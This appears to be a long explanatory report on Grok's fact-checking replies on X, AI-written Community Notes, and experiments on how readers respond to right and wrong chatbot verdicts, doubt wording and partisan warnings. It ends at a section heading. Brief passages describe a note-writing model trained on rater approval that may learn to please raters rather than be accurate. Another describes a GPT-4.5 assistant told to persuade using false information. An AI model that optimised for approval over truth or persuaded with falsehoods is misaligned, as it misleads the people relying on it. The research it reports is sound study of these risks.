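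NewsGuard published its results two weeks before the election, so a few of the posts may have received notes later. Wack and Warren found that 7.0% of the posts Grok had judged false had a note showing on X. NewsGuard's results imply a similar figure, 6.9%, even though the two groups chose their posts in quite different ways.

### When an AI wrote the note

Only people wrote Community Notes until September 2025, when X admitted the first automated writer. Indicator put AI's share of visible notes at an average of 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. It found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

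The company that operates Grok also runs the largest AI writer of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company, then called SpaceXAI, report that this program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. It drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. Questions to Grok also influence which posts the program looks at, because X gives AI writers lists of posts that may need a note, and a single signal, such as a user asking "@grok is this true?", can put a post on the longest list.

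The program does more checking than Grok can in a one-minute reply. One filter predicts whether a post is likely to get a note. The two models then research the post, and may write nothing if it seems accurate or they can't find good sources. Further filters reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. One of these filters compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If the draft says an image comes from an older event, the source has to contain the same image. A check like this could have caught Grok's mistake about the fake airport video.

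Most drafts never reach the public. Over four weeks in June, 682,889 posts passed through the longest list. The program drafted notes on 76,787 of these, submitted notes on 8,981, and got a note displayed on 946. It also monitors ratings as they arrive and withdraws poorly rated notes.

Human contributors still decide which notes X shows, and they rate AI notes helpful about as often as human-written ones, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. AI has also added notes to posts that had none. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the daily number of visible notes by 86% in a year, and 42% of the posts with a visible note in June had only AI-written proposals. NewsGuard's result suggests that coverage of false election claims was still poor after most of that growth.

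The change makes a note less useful as a second opinion on Grok. If one model from the Grok family wrote the note and another wrote the reply, both may have found the same article and misread it in the same way. Raters are still an independent check, but only if they open the source. Training a model on what raters have approved is also risky, because it learns to write notes that raters will like, and these are not always accurate. Miller and colleagues report how often raters accept the program's notes but do not report how often the notes are right.

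Some of the previous section's worries about the operator apply here too, though less strongly. The company has released the Community Writer's code and the prompts for its writers and filters, and X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. Anyone can therefore check, for instance, whether the program avoids posts by Musk, which would be much harder with Grok's replies. Readers can see whether AI wrote a note by opening its detail page, where purple text identifies AI notes.

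### Whether Grok has drawn people away from Community Notes

Someone who can get an answer from Grok in a minute has less reason to request a note, and contributors may see less point in writing one. Two studies of spring 2025 seem to disagree about whether this happened.

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it, then compared the projection with the three months after the launch. Indicator reports that note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Bobek and colleagues looked at individual posts. After controlling for a post's popularity, subject and author, they found no significant association between how often people tagged Grok under it and whether users requested a note or whether X showed one. They conclude that the two systems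 run largely in parallel.

Both results can be correct. Suppose that before the launch users requested notes on 100 of every 1,000 disputed posts, and that afterwards they requested notes on 80, whether people had tagged Grok once or ten times under the post. Zhou and Hou would find a 20% fall. Bobek and colleagues would find no association between tagging and note requests, because the rate is 80 per 1,000 at every level of tagging. Their data start on the day of the launch and include only posts where someone tagged Grok, so they can't compare these posts with earlier or untagged ones. They say they can't determine whether Grok influences the notes.

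Zhou and Hou's design can detect a general fall but can't easily show what caused it. Anything else that changed in March 2025 would look like an effect of Grok, and three months is a short period to project a trend from. Those months included the inauguration of a new president, when people may have argued about politics more than usual. Indicator described signs of fatigue among contributors later that year, and Grok is only one possible reason for them. Renault and colleagues noticed the same drop in proposed notes and suspect that chatbots substitute for notes more than they complement them, but they don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the drop.

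Grok therefore seems likely to be replacing some Community Notes, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. X may have created a better test in March 2026, when it restricted Grok's tagged replies to subscribers. If Grok had been replacing notes, users who lost access should have requested more of them. But by then the two systems were no longer separate, because questions to Grok had begun to send posts to AI note writers. A user who tags Grok today may unknowingly help produce a note.

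### Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with its own notes system, based on the algorithm X had published. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, explains that users, not the company, decide which posts get notes. That month Meta also began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation, has said that notes do not adequately replace fact-checking.

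Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. That is about 210 a day across three very large platforms, close to the company's stated average of 240. About a quarter were on US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had once barred its fact-checkers from flagging. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

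Readers on Threads should therefore not assume that a post with a note is false. They also have less data than readers on X for judging the system as a whole. Meta publishes only a daily selection of about 40 notes, without the ratings or rejected drafts, so outsiders can't calculate coverage or speed as Wack and Warren did. Laprevotte reports that, according to Meta, 6% of proposed notes were published. There seems to be no comparison yet of Meta's notes with its chatbot's replies.

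### Using a note and a chatbot's reply together

Since notes on X never confirm a post, a note and a chatbot can agree only when both object to it. How much their agreement adds depends on where each got its information. A reply that cites the note, as many of Grok's did under the airport video, adds no evidence. The two are closer to independent opinions if Grok answered hours before the note appeared, a person wrote the note, and they link to different sources.

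A visible note is fairly strong evidence on its own that a post is false. In Wack and Warren's data, X showed a note on 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true and 7.0% of those it judged false. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, a note would lower the probability that a post is true from 50% to about 19% (a likelihood ratio of 1.6 ÷ 7.0, or 0.23). The real effect is probably larger, because Grok's mistakes put some false posts in the first group and some true posts in the second, which makes the note rates for true and false posts look closer than they are.

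When the two seem to conflict, the reader should first check whether they address the same claim. Grok judged 152 of the 968 posts with a visible note to be true. Wack and Warren had an LLM classify the 171 notes on those posts, and 57.3% said the central claim was false. Another 37.4% accepted or didn't dispute the claim, but objected to the post's framing, added context, corrected a detail, or pointed out that the facts had since changed. In these cases, Grok and the note can both be right. One such note began by granting that "the core story is true".

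If the reply and the note contradict each other on the central claim, it helps to compare when each was posted. Grok usually replied first, perhaps before any reporting existed, and might answer differently now. It also helps to open the note's source, which normally takes less time than finding one for an unsourced reply. A reader who can't do either has more reason to believe the note, because it usually comes later and people with different politics approved it. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested which of the two is right more often when they conflict. The preference for the note should be weaker for old posts about changing events, because X stops updating a note's status after two weeks. It should disappear if the chatbot's reply links to a document that plainly settles the question.

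A screenshot of a note needs more caution than a note under a post, because it may show a draft that only contributors can see. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken draft about a video of a protest in Boston that spread as a screenshot although raters had never approved it. Readers can open the post to check whether X displays the note.

Most disputed posts have no note, and the absence of one is only very weak evidence that a post is true. In the same data, X showed no note on 98.4% of the posts that Grok judged true and 93.0% of those it judged false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 98.4 ÷ 93.0, or 1.06, which raises a 50% prior probability that a post is true to 51%. After correcting for Grok's mistakes at the rates that Perplexity's check suggested, the result is still only about 52%. The absence of a note means even less in a post's first hours, because most of the notes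 that will eventually appear aren't up yet.

The absence of a note is slightly stronger evidence that a post is accurate when the post is several days old and very popular, since contributors write more notes on such posts. But Wack and Warren found that posts with a visible note received only 11.1% of the likes on posts that Grok had judged false. A reader who sees a popular post without a note should judge it, and any chatbot's reply beneath it, as if Community Notes did not exist.

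## Whether readers follow right answers more than wrong ones

When a post has no Community Note, a chatbot's reply may be the only assessment readers see. The reply helps them most if they believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers can test whether people do this by showing them right, wrong and inconclusive verdicts and comparing how much each kind changes their beliefs.

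Studies that use only correct verdicts can't show whether readers follow right answers more than wrong ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's agreement with an AI system on fact-checking questions rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its answers. But the system was always right on those questions, so someone who believed everything it wrote would have got a perfect score.

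### Measuring what a verdict does to belief

Truth discernment is the difference between a person's belief in true claims and their belief in false ones. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 35% of false ones has a discernment of 25 percentage points. Someone who believes either everything or nothing scores zero. Discernment is therefore a better measure than belief in false claims alone, which would also fall if a fact-check made people doubt all news.

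Discernment, the gap between a reader's belief in true posts and her belief in false ones, can improve even if she can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose any verdict moves her belief by 10 points in the direction of the verdict, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time about both true and false posts. On average, her belief in true posts then rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points and her belief in false ones falls by 6, so her discernment improves by 12. Yet she follows wrong answers as far as right ones, and the whole gain comes from the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot were right half the time, she would gain nothing on average, and if it were right 40% of the time, she would end up further from the truth.

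Suppose another reader moves 10 points for right answers but only 4 for wrong ones. He gains an average of 7.2 points from the 80% chatbot, not much more than she does, but he still gains 3 points from the 50% chatbot. Resisting wrong answers therefore matters most on subjects where a chatbot is least reliable, such as war footage.

A reader who follows right and wrong answers equally may still be reasoning well. By Bayes' rule, if she cannot tell which of a chatbot's verdicts of "false" are mistaken, she should give them all the same weight. Her trust is calibrated if that weight matches the chatbot's record on such questions. To follow right answers more than wrong ones, she needs some clue to which are which, such as her own knowledge, a source she can open or a sign of doubt in the reply.

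### Forty headlines and an older ChatGPT

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people respond to a chatbot's fact-checks. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to see the headlines alone, with a ChatGPT fact-check, or with a button that revealed the fact-check. A year later, at reviewers' request, they recruited more people, who read fact-checks written by humans.

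The fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, which answered without searching the web. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and giving an unsure answer on 13. Catching 90% of the false headlines doesn't show that the model could tell true from false, because a program that called every headline false would have caught all of them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counts unsure answers as wrong and puts the model's accuracy at 52%.

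The fact-checks did not improve discernment on average. Among people who had to see them, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher), so the drop may be due to chance. Among people who had the button, it was 0.3 points lower. Discernment in sharing hardly changed in either group.

Separating the results by ChatGPT's verdict shows clearer effects than the averages do. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, people who saw the fact-check were 12.8 points less likely to believe the headline than people who did not. When it was unsure about a false headline, they were 9.1 points more likely to believe it. Its right verdicts had no clear effect on belief, but people were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that it called true.

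On this evidence, readers followed ChatGPT's wrong answers more than its right ones. But this was a weak test of right answers, because ChatGPT recognised only three true headlines as true, and if most people already doubted the false ones, a correct "false" verdict could not change many minds. Just six headlines account for about three-quarters of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false lowered it by 12.8 × 4/20 ≈ 2.6 points, and the two false headlines that it was unsure about lowered it by 9.1 × 2/20 ≈ 0.9 points.

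ChatGPT's unsure answers often began by calling the claim possible and then stated that ChatGPT had no information about it. A reader may take "possible" as mild support, even though the answer contains no evidence either way. Only two false headlines received unsure answers, so the result may depend on how ChatGPT happened to word those two.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. Every human fact-check was right, opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, whereas ChatGPT was right about half the time and often hedged. The result therefore doesn't show that people trust humans more than machines. Testing that fairly would require equally accurate fact-checks from both, in the same format.

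People who had the button used it for about half the headlines. Those who pressed it were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this, because people may have pressed the button mainly for headlines they already believed. The same problem affects any comparison between X users who tag Grok and users who don't. Someone who sees Grok's reply without having asked for it is more like the people who had to see the fact-check.

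### Newer chatbots with a political slant

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested much better fact-checkers in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each was told to express its side's principles and could search only that side's news sites, plus fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Each had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources.

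Each participant rated eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust, asked a chatbot at least one question about each, and rated them again. In the first experiment people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second they chose one and used it for all eight. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headlines were true.

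The table gives the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| Chatbot's verdict | Headline | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Unverifiable | True | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| Unverifiable | False | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A mistaken "False" verdict lowered trust in a headline at least as much as a correct one. This may be partly because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. A mistaken "True" raised trust only about half as much as a correct one in the first experiment, and a quarter as much in the second. People therefore seem to have partly resisted false confirmations, but not false debunkings. False debunkings also mislead people, though public concern about chatbots tends to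 focus on the falsehoods they confirm.

The label "unverifiable" mostly lowered trust, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised belief in false headlines. Readers are less likely to mistake a plain label at the start of a reply for support than a paragraph that begins by calling the claim possible. But readers who treat "unverifiable" as a weaker form of "false" will also doubt true reports that are too new to confirm.

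The chatbots' politics made little difference to these results. In the first experiment, participants' trust in a correctly confirmed headline rose less when the headline and the chatbot were both far from their views, and more when they saw the chatbot as moderate. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. A slanted chatbot that makes a mistake can therefore mislead readers who disagree with its politics as well as those who agree.

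The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Some people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it, which would exaggerate the effect of both right and wrong verdicts. Wrong verdicts were also rare, so the figures for them are based on far fewer ratings than the figures for right ones.

### Why the results differ

Both studies found that wrong verdicts mislead people, but only the newer one found a clear benefit from right verdicts. He and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants talked to a live chatbot instead of reading a screenshot.

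The difference in accuracy alone could explain much of the difference in average results, even if people responded to the chatbots in the same way. If the newer chatbots had been right about only half of the true headlines and wrong about the rest, and people had reacted as they did in the first experiment, the average change in trust would have been 0.5 × 0.93 − 0.5 × 0.96, or almost zero.

ChatGPT's correct verdicts had little effect on belief, and accuracy doesn't explain why. The choice of headlines may have contributed. DeVerna and colleagues note that their true headlines were more recent than their false ones, so the false stories were more likely to be in ChatGPT's training data. Participants may have heard those stories too, in which case a correct verdict would have told them little. The response scale also affects whether a change is recorded. Someone who moves from complete to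 mild distrust of a headline gives a different answer on a five-point scale, but would answer "no" both times if asked whether the headline is accurate.

Participants also encountered fact-checks differently in the two studies. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, they either read a fact-check that somebody else had requested or chose whether to reveal one. In the newer study, by He and colleagues, they had to ask a question themselves and could ask as many more as they liked. The newer study is therefore a better guide to requesters than to bystanders, who usually read a single reply and move on.

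### Making the chatbot wrong on purpose

In both studies of headlines, the researchers did not control which of the chatbot's verdicts were wrong, and it probably made more mistakes on harder headlines. People may therefore have reacted differently to right and wrong verdicts because the headlines differed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by deciding in advance when the chatbot would be wrong.

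The participants, all psychology students, answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student about a question the student had felt unsure about.

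When students did not learn the correct answers along the way, the assistant's record made no difference to whether they followed it. They adopted its final answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 88% if it had been right in half of them, and 89% if it had been wrong in all four. Whether the final answer was right made no difference either.

Students did better on questions they had answered confidently, which were the subject of the first four conversations. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This is the clearest evidence that people can follow right answers more than wrong ones, but it comes from the questions where they need help least. Someone who asks Grok about an unfamiliar photograph is more like a student who is unsure of the answer.

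The assistant also talked some confident students out of correct answers. In another experiment, it ended by arguing against a correct answer that students had been 95% sure of on average. Without feedback, 38% of students gave up the answer if the assistant had been right earlier, and 48% did if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Other students read only a one-line message naming the wrong answer, with no argument, and 16% to 19% of them adopted it. That message is closer to what a bystander sees on social media, although Grok's replies usually include at least a sentence of explanation.

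GPT-4.5 was told to persuade as effectively as it could and was allowed to use false information, so these rates are probably higher than a normal fact-check would produce. They are still useful for comparing right and wrong answers, because the model argued equally hard for both.

### Telling readers how sure the model is

A model often has some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but readers don't see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read only the models' answers and explanations. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, using multiple-choice and trivia questions and three models from 2023 and 2024.

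The researchers measured two gaps between the models and their readers. One is the calibration gap, which arose because people's confidence matched the models' overall accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people who expected a chatbot's normal performance would have looked overconfident.

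The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions explains less of this gap. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

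Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were smaller. Matched wording therefore lowers trust mainly in answers that are more likely to be wrong. It did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because they seldom knew better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answers. But a bystander on X doesn't have to choose an answer, so she can treat "I am not sure" as a reason to leave the question open.

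Even an honest signal would flag some right answers and miss some wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies that used the same measure of discrimination and finds that models usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. To give very few wrong verdicts, Grok might therefore have to decline to answer far more often than it does now.

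How a chatbot words its doubt also matters. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, the AI's answers to half of the questions expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems". They agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expressions of doubt. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

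Because accuracy rose, first-person doubt must have reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. The system was right on half of the questions, so an equal drop in reliance on right and wrong answers would have left accuracy unchanged. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggests this. The result is surprising because they added the doubt at random, so it gave no hint about which answers were wrong. The doubt probably prompted some participants to check other sources, which they were free to use. People scrolling through X may be less willing to check.

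### Confidence labels and highlighted words

A confidence label is simpler than careful wording, but the largest experiment suggests that it has little effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Most screenshots also indicated high or low confidence, through a label, a percentage or a phrase about what sources or experts agree on.

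People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62, regardless of whether the answers were marked as high or low confidence. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. This difference was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the marking changed trust in all answers without helping people spot the wrong ones. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

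Warren and colleagues assigned high- and low-confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right. Labels that tracked accuracy would help more, because they would raise trust mainly in right answers. But if people reacted to them as they did in this study, even labels that were never wrong would widen the gap in trust between right and wrong answers by only about 0.15 points.

People also disagree about what a confidence label means. In interviews, some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One participant said a very confident answer meant the system had already verified it, so she would not need to. For readers like her, a "high confidence" label on a wrong answer could be worse than no label. A label would at least need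 an explanation of what the number measures.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single words or parts of words, for relations within the answer and for the answer as a whole. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors. Marking uncertain relations led people to open fewer links and run fewer searches, perhaps because they felt that the checking had already been done. By contrast, in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues discuss, highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people reject more of the right ones.

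### Citations, warnings and feedback

Adding sources to an answer tends to increase trust in it, whether or not the sources support it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or made up. Trust fell once people checked the references and found them inaccurate. A citation therefore lowers reliance on wrong answers only if the reader opens it, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often do not. They also review work in which people who checked sources became better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still followed some wrong answers.

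This suggests that operators should make sources quicker to check as well as more common. Interviewees wanted to see the passage an answer relied on, and earlier research found that readers engaged more with evidence they could unfold beside the claim than with links to another site. If a reply on X quoted the sentence from the council minutes that settles a question, a bystander could compare the verdict with the evidence in a few seconds, though she would still have to trust that the quotation was genuine or open the link.

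General warnings seem much weaker. The students who followed an assistant that was always wrong had read instructions warning that "The advisor may not always be correct" and telling them to think critically. All the students read this, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the warning reduced their trust, but 89% of them still adopted the assistant's final answer. A warning that applies equally to every answer also doesn't help readers tell which ones to doubt.

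Of these remedies, feedback had the largest effect. When an assistant had always been wrong, students adopted its final answer 61% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, compared with 89% without feedback. When an assistant had always been right, they adopted its final answer 95% of the time with feedback and 90% without. Jones and colleagues ran the experiments with and without feedback at different times, but they confirmed the effect in another experiment that randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not.

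In the same experiment, the assistant's final answer was always wrong. When its four earlier answers had been right, 67% of students who had received feedback on them gave up their own correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received none. When the four earlier answers had been wrong, feedback reduced that share from 48% to 21%. Feedback therefore helped students judge how far to trust the assistant in general, but it made those with a good assistant more likely to accept its occasional mistakes.

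Something similar could happen on X if Grok's replies showed how accurate it had been on recent questions of the same kind. Readers would have good reason to trust it more on sports results and less on war footage. But a high score on sports would also make a rare wrong sports result more convincing, so readers would still need a source to check. Grok users rarely get such feedback now, because they aren't told when a verdict they read last week turns out to be wrong.

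### A test in real threads

No published study seems to have measured what bystanders believe after reading a chatbot's reply in a real thread. Bobek and colleagues recorded how people used Grok, and Renault and colleagues tested reactions to chatbot fact-checks in a survey. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 corrections in live threads, half of them made through Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections people wrote themselves had drawn a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. But the lack of attacks doesn't show that anyone believed the corrections, and people may see little point in insulting a chatbot.

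Researchers could run a better test with volunteers who install a browser extension. When a volunteer opened a thread in which Grok had given a verdict, the extension would randomly show or hide the verdict and record whether it appeared on the screen. Later that day, the volunteer would rate how likely the post's claim was to be true, from 0 to 100, and answer questions about other posts so that the purpose was less obvious. Asking only once would avoid the pressure to change an earlier rating. Asking some volunteers again a week later would show whether any effect lasted.

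Professional fact-checkers would rate the posts once the facts were established, without seeing Grok's verdicts. For each kind of reply (right, wrong, mixed or declining to give a verdict), the researchers could then compare volunteers who saw it with volunteers for whom the extension had hidden it. They should analyse "true" and "false" verdicts separately, since He and colleagues found that people resisted one kind of mistake more than the other. They should also sample replies in proportion to how many views they get, since most get very few.

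Posts where Grok makes mistakes probably differ from posts where it doesn't, but researchers could avoid this problem by using posts that have received both a "true" and a "false" verdict from Grok. Under each post, the extension could show some volunteers only the right reply, others only the wrong one, and the rest neither. All of them would judge the same claim, and the researchers would not have to invent any falsehoods, because both replies would already be public.

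Suppose volunteers who see the right reply give a true claim a 62% chance of being true on average, those who see the wrong reply give it 41%, and those who see neither give it 50%. The right reply moves belief by 12 points and the wrong one by 9, so people follow right answers more by 3 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study would need about 1,700 independent answers in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two shifts. That is about 5,100 in total, roughly the number of people in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Detecting a 3-point difference would require nearly three times as many.

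The extension could also record whether volunteers opened a link or looked for more information. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a laboratory experiment, combined right and wrong advice with high and low certainty. Participants could choose to do more research instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. A live test should count that choice as a separate outcome, because a reader who opens the source cited in a doubtful reply has used the reply well, even if her belief hasn't changed yet.

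## How the chatbot's name and the reader's politics change its influence

Grok's public replies carry its name, which many readers associate with Elon Musk and his politics. A Republican and a Democrat may therefore give the same reply different weight. Either reader is making a mistake if they trust Grok more or less than its accuracy justifies.

### Who asks which chatbot

Republicans and Democrats in the US already tend to ask different chatbots for fact-checks. Renault and colleagues report in *@Grok Is This True?* that people who requested fact-checks from Grok in 2025 were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. According to Rand, one of the three researchers, Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

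Posts by Republicans were about twice as likely as posts by Democrats to attract a fact-check request, and users from both parties were more likely to question them. Republicans may question their own side more because they see more of its posts, or because more of those posts look doubtful. In the Scaling Laws podcast episode *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), Rand described two earlier studies that support the second explanation. In one, politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the news that Republicans shared as less accurate. In the other, Community Notes that had won approval across viewpoints flagged Republicans more often.

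This pattern means that when Grok calls a Republican's post false, the person who asked is often a Republican too, and may take the correction more seriously than one from a newspaper. But many bystanders in the thread will be Democrats, who did not choose Grok and may dislike it.

### The same fact-check with and without a name

Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 American adults to test whether a chatbot's name changes its influence. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. Participants read fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity, with or without the chatbot's name, and the researchers measured how much more accurate the participants' beliefs became.

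The fact-checks moved beliefs towards the verdict about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The comparison is loose because those studies used different claims and people. Still, it suggests that readers don't dismiss a fact-check merely because a chatbot wrote it.

Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok was the source, but the researchers found no such split for Perplexity. Republicans presumably gave the named Grok more weight and Democrats less, since Republicans use it more and Rand describes trust in Grok as "highly polarized". The wording of Grok's fact-checks can't easily explain the split, because it appeared when people learned the name. A general disagreement between the parties about AI can't easily explain it either, because that should have divided them over Perplexity too. Fewer people probably have an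 opinion about Perplexity or the people who run it, though that could change.

An average can hide this kind of effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnamed fact-check moves members of both parties by 10 points, and that adding Grok's name raises this to 13 for Republicans and lowers it to 7 for Democrats. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 10, but a Republican and a Democrat who started with the same belief end up 6 points apart after reading the same correct answer. Grok always replies under its own name on X, so the polarised result applies there.

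### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other side

Grok already had a reputation before the experiment, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave ChatGPT a reputation for political bias and measured how it affected the chatbot's persuasiveness. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The model, GPT-4.1, was told to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

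Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group saw no message.
- The second group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and are not definitive sources on contested issues.
- The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side, so its answers might too.
- The fourth group read the same warning, along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

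Republicans in the fourth group learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of these facts were true, and the Republicans and Democrats then talked to the same chatbot.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The lighter warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The general warning had no detectable effect. In the control group, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the belief or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

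Republicans who saw no message were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. But the warnings had a similar effect on both parties, and on strong and weak partisans. People kept paying attention, and after the stronger warning they wrote more and argued more. Bystanders on X mostly don't argue with Grok, so a warning might affect them differently, perhaps by making them skip its reply.

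Speaking on Scaling Laws, Rand described two related, unpublished experiments. In one, telling people that a model can be instructed to take a side halved its power to change their minds about housing policy. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general warning had no effect, but their warning mentioned leftover bias in a system that its designers were trying to keep balanced, while Rand's raised the possibility of a deliberate agenda. People may worry more about a deliberate agenda, which could explain the different results.

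In the other experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory read that the AI had learned from politicians and news channels on the other side. They rated it as more biased, but it changed their beliefs just as much. Rand's explanation is that the source matters less when the content is convincing by itself. In one of his group's earlier conversations, a man argued that jet fuel can't melt steel, so the fires could not have brought down the World Trade Center. The chatbot replied that steel loses half its strength at 650°C, far below its melting point. Once someone has heard this, it hardly matters who said it. The arguments about rent control are more complicated, and a reader who can't judge them has to judge the speaker instead.

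Grok's replies often resemble the rent control case more than the steel one. They are short and most don't name a source, so the text may contain little to convince a doubtful reader. Grok's name probably matters most in those replies.

### Republicans and fact-checks of Trump

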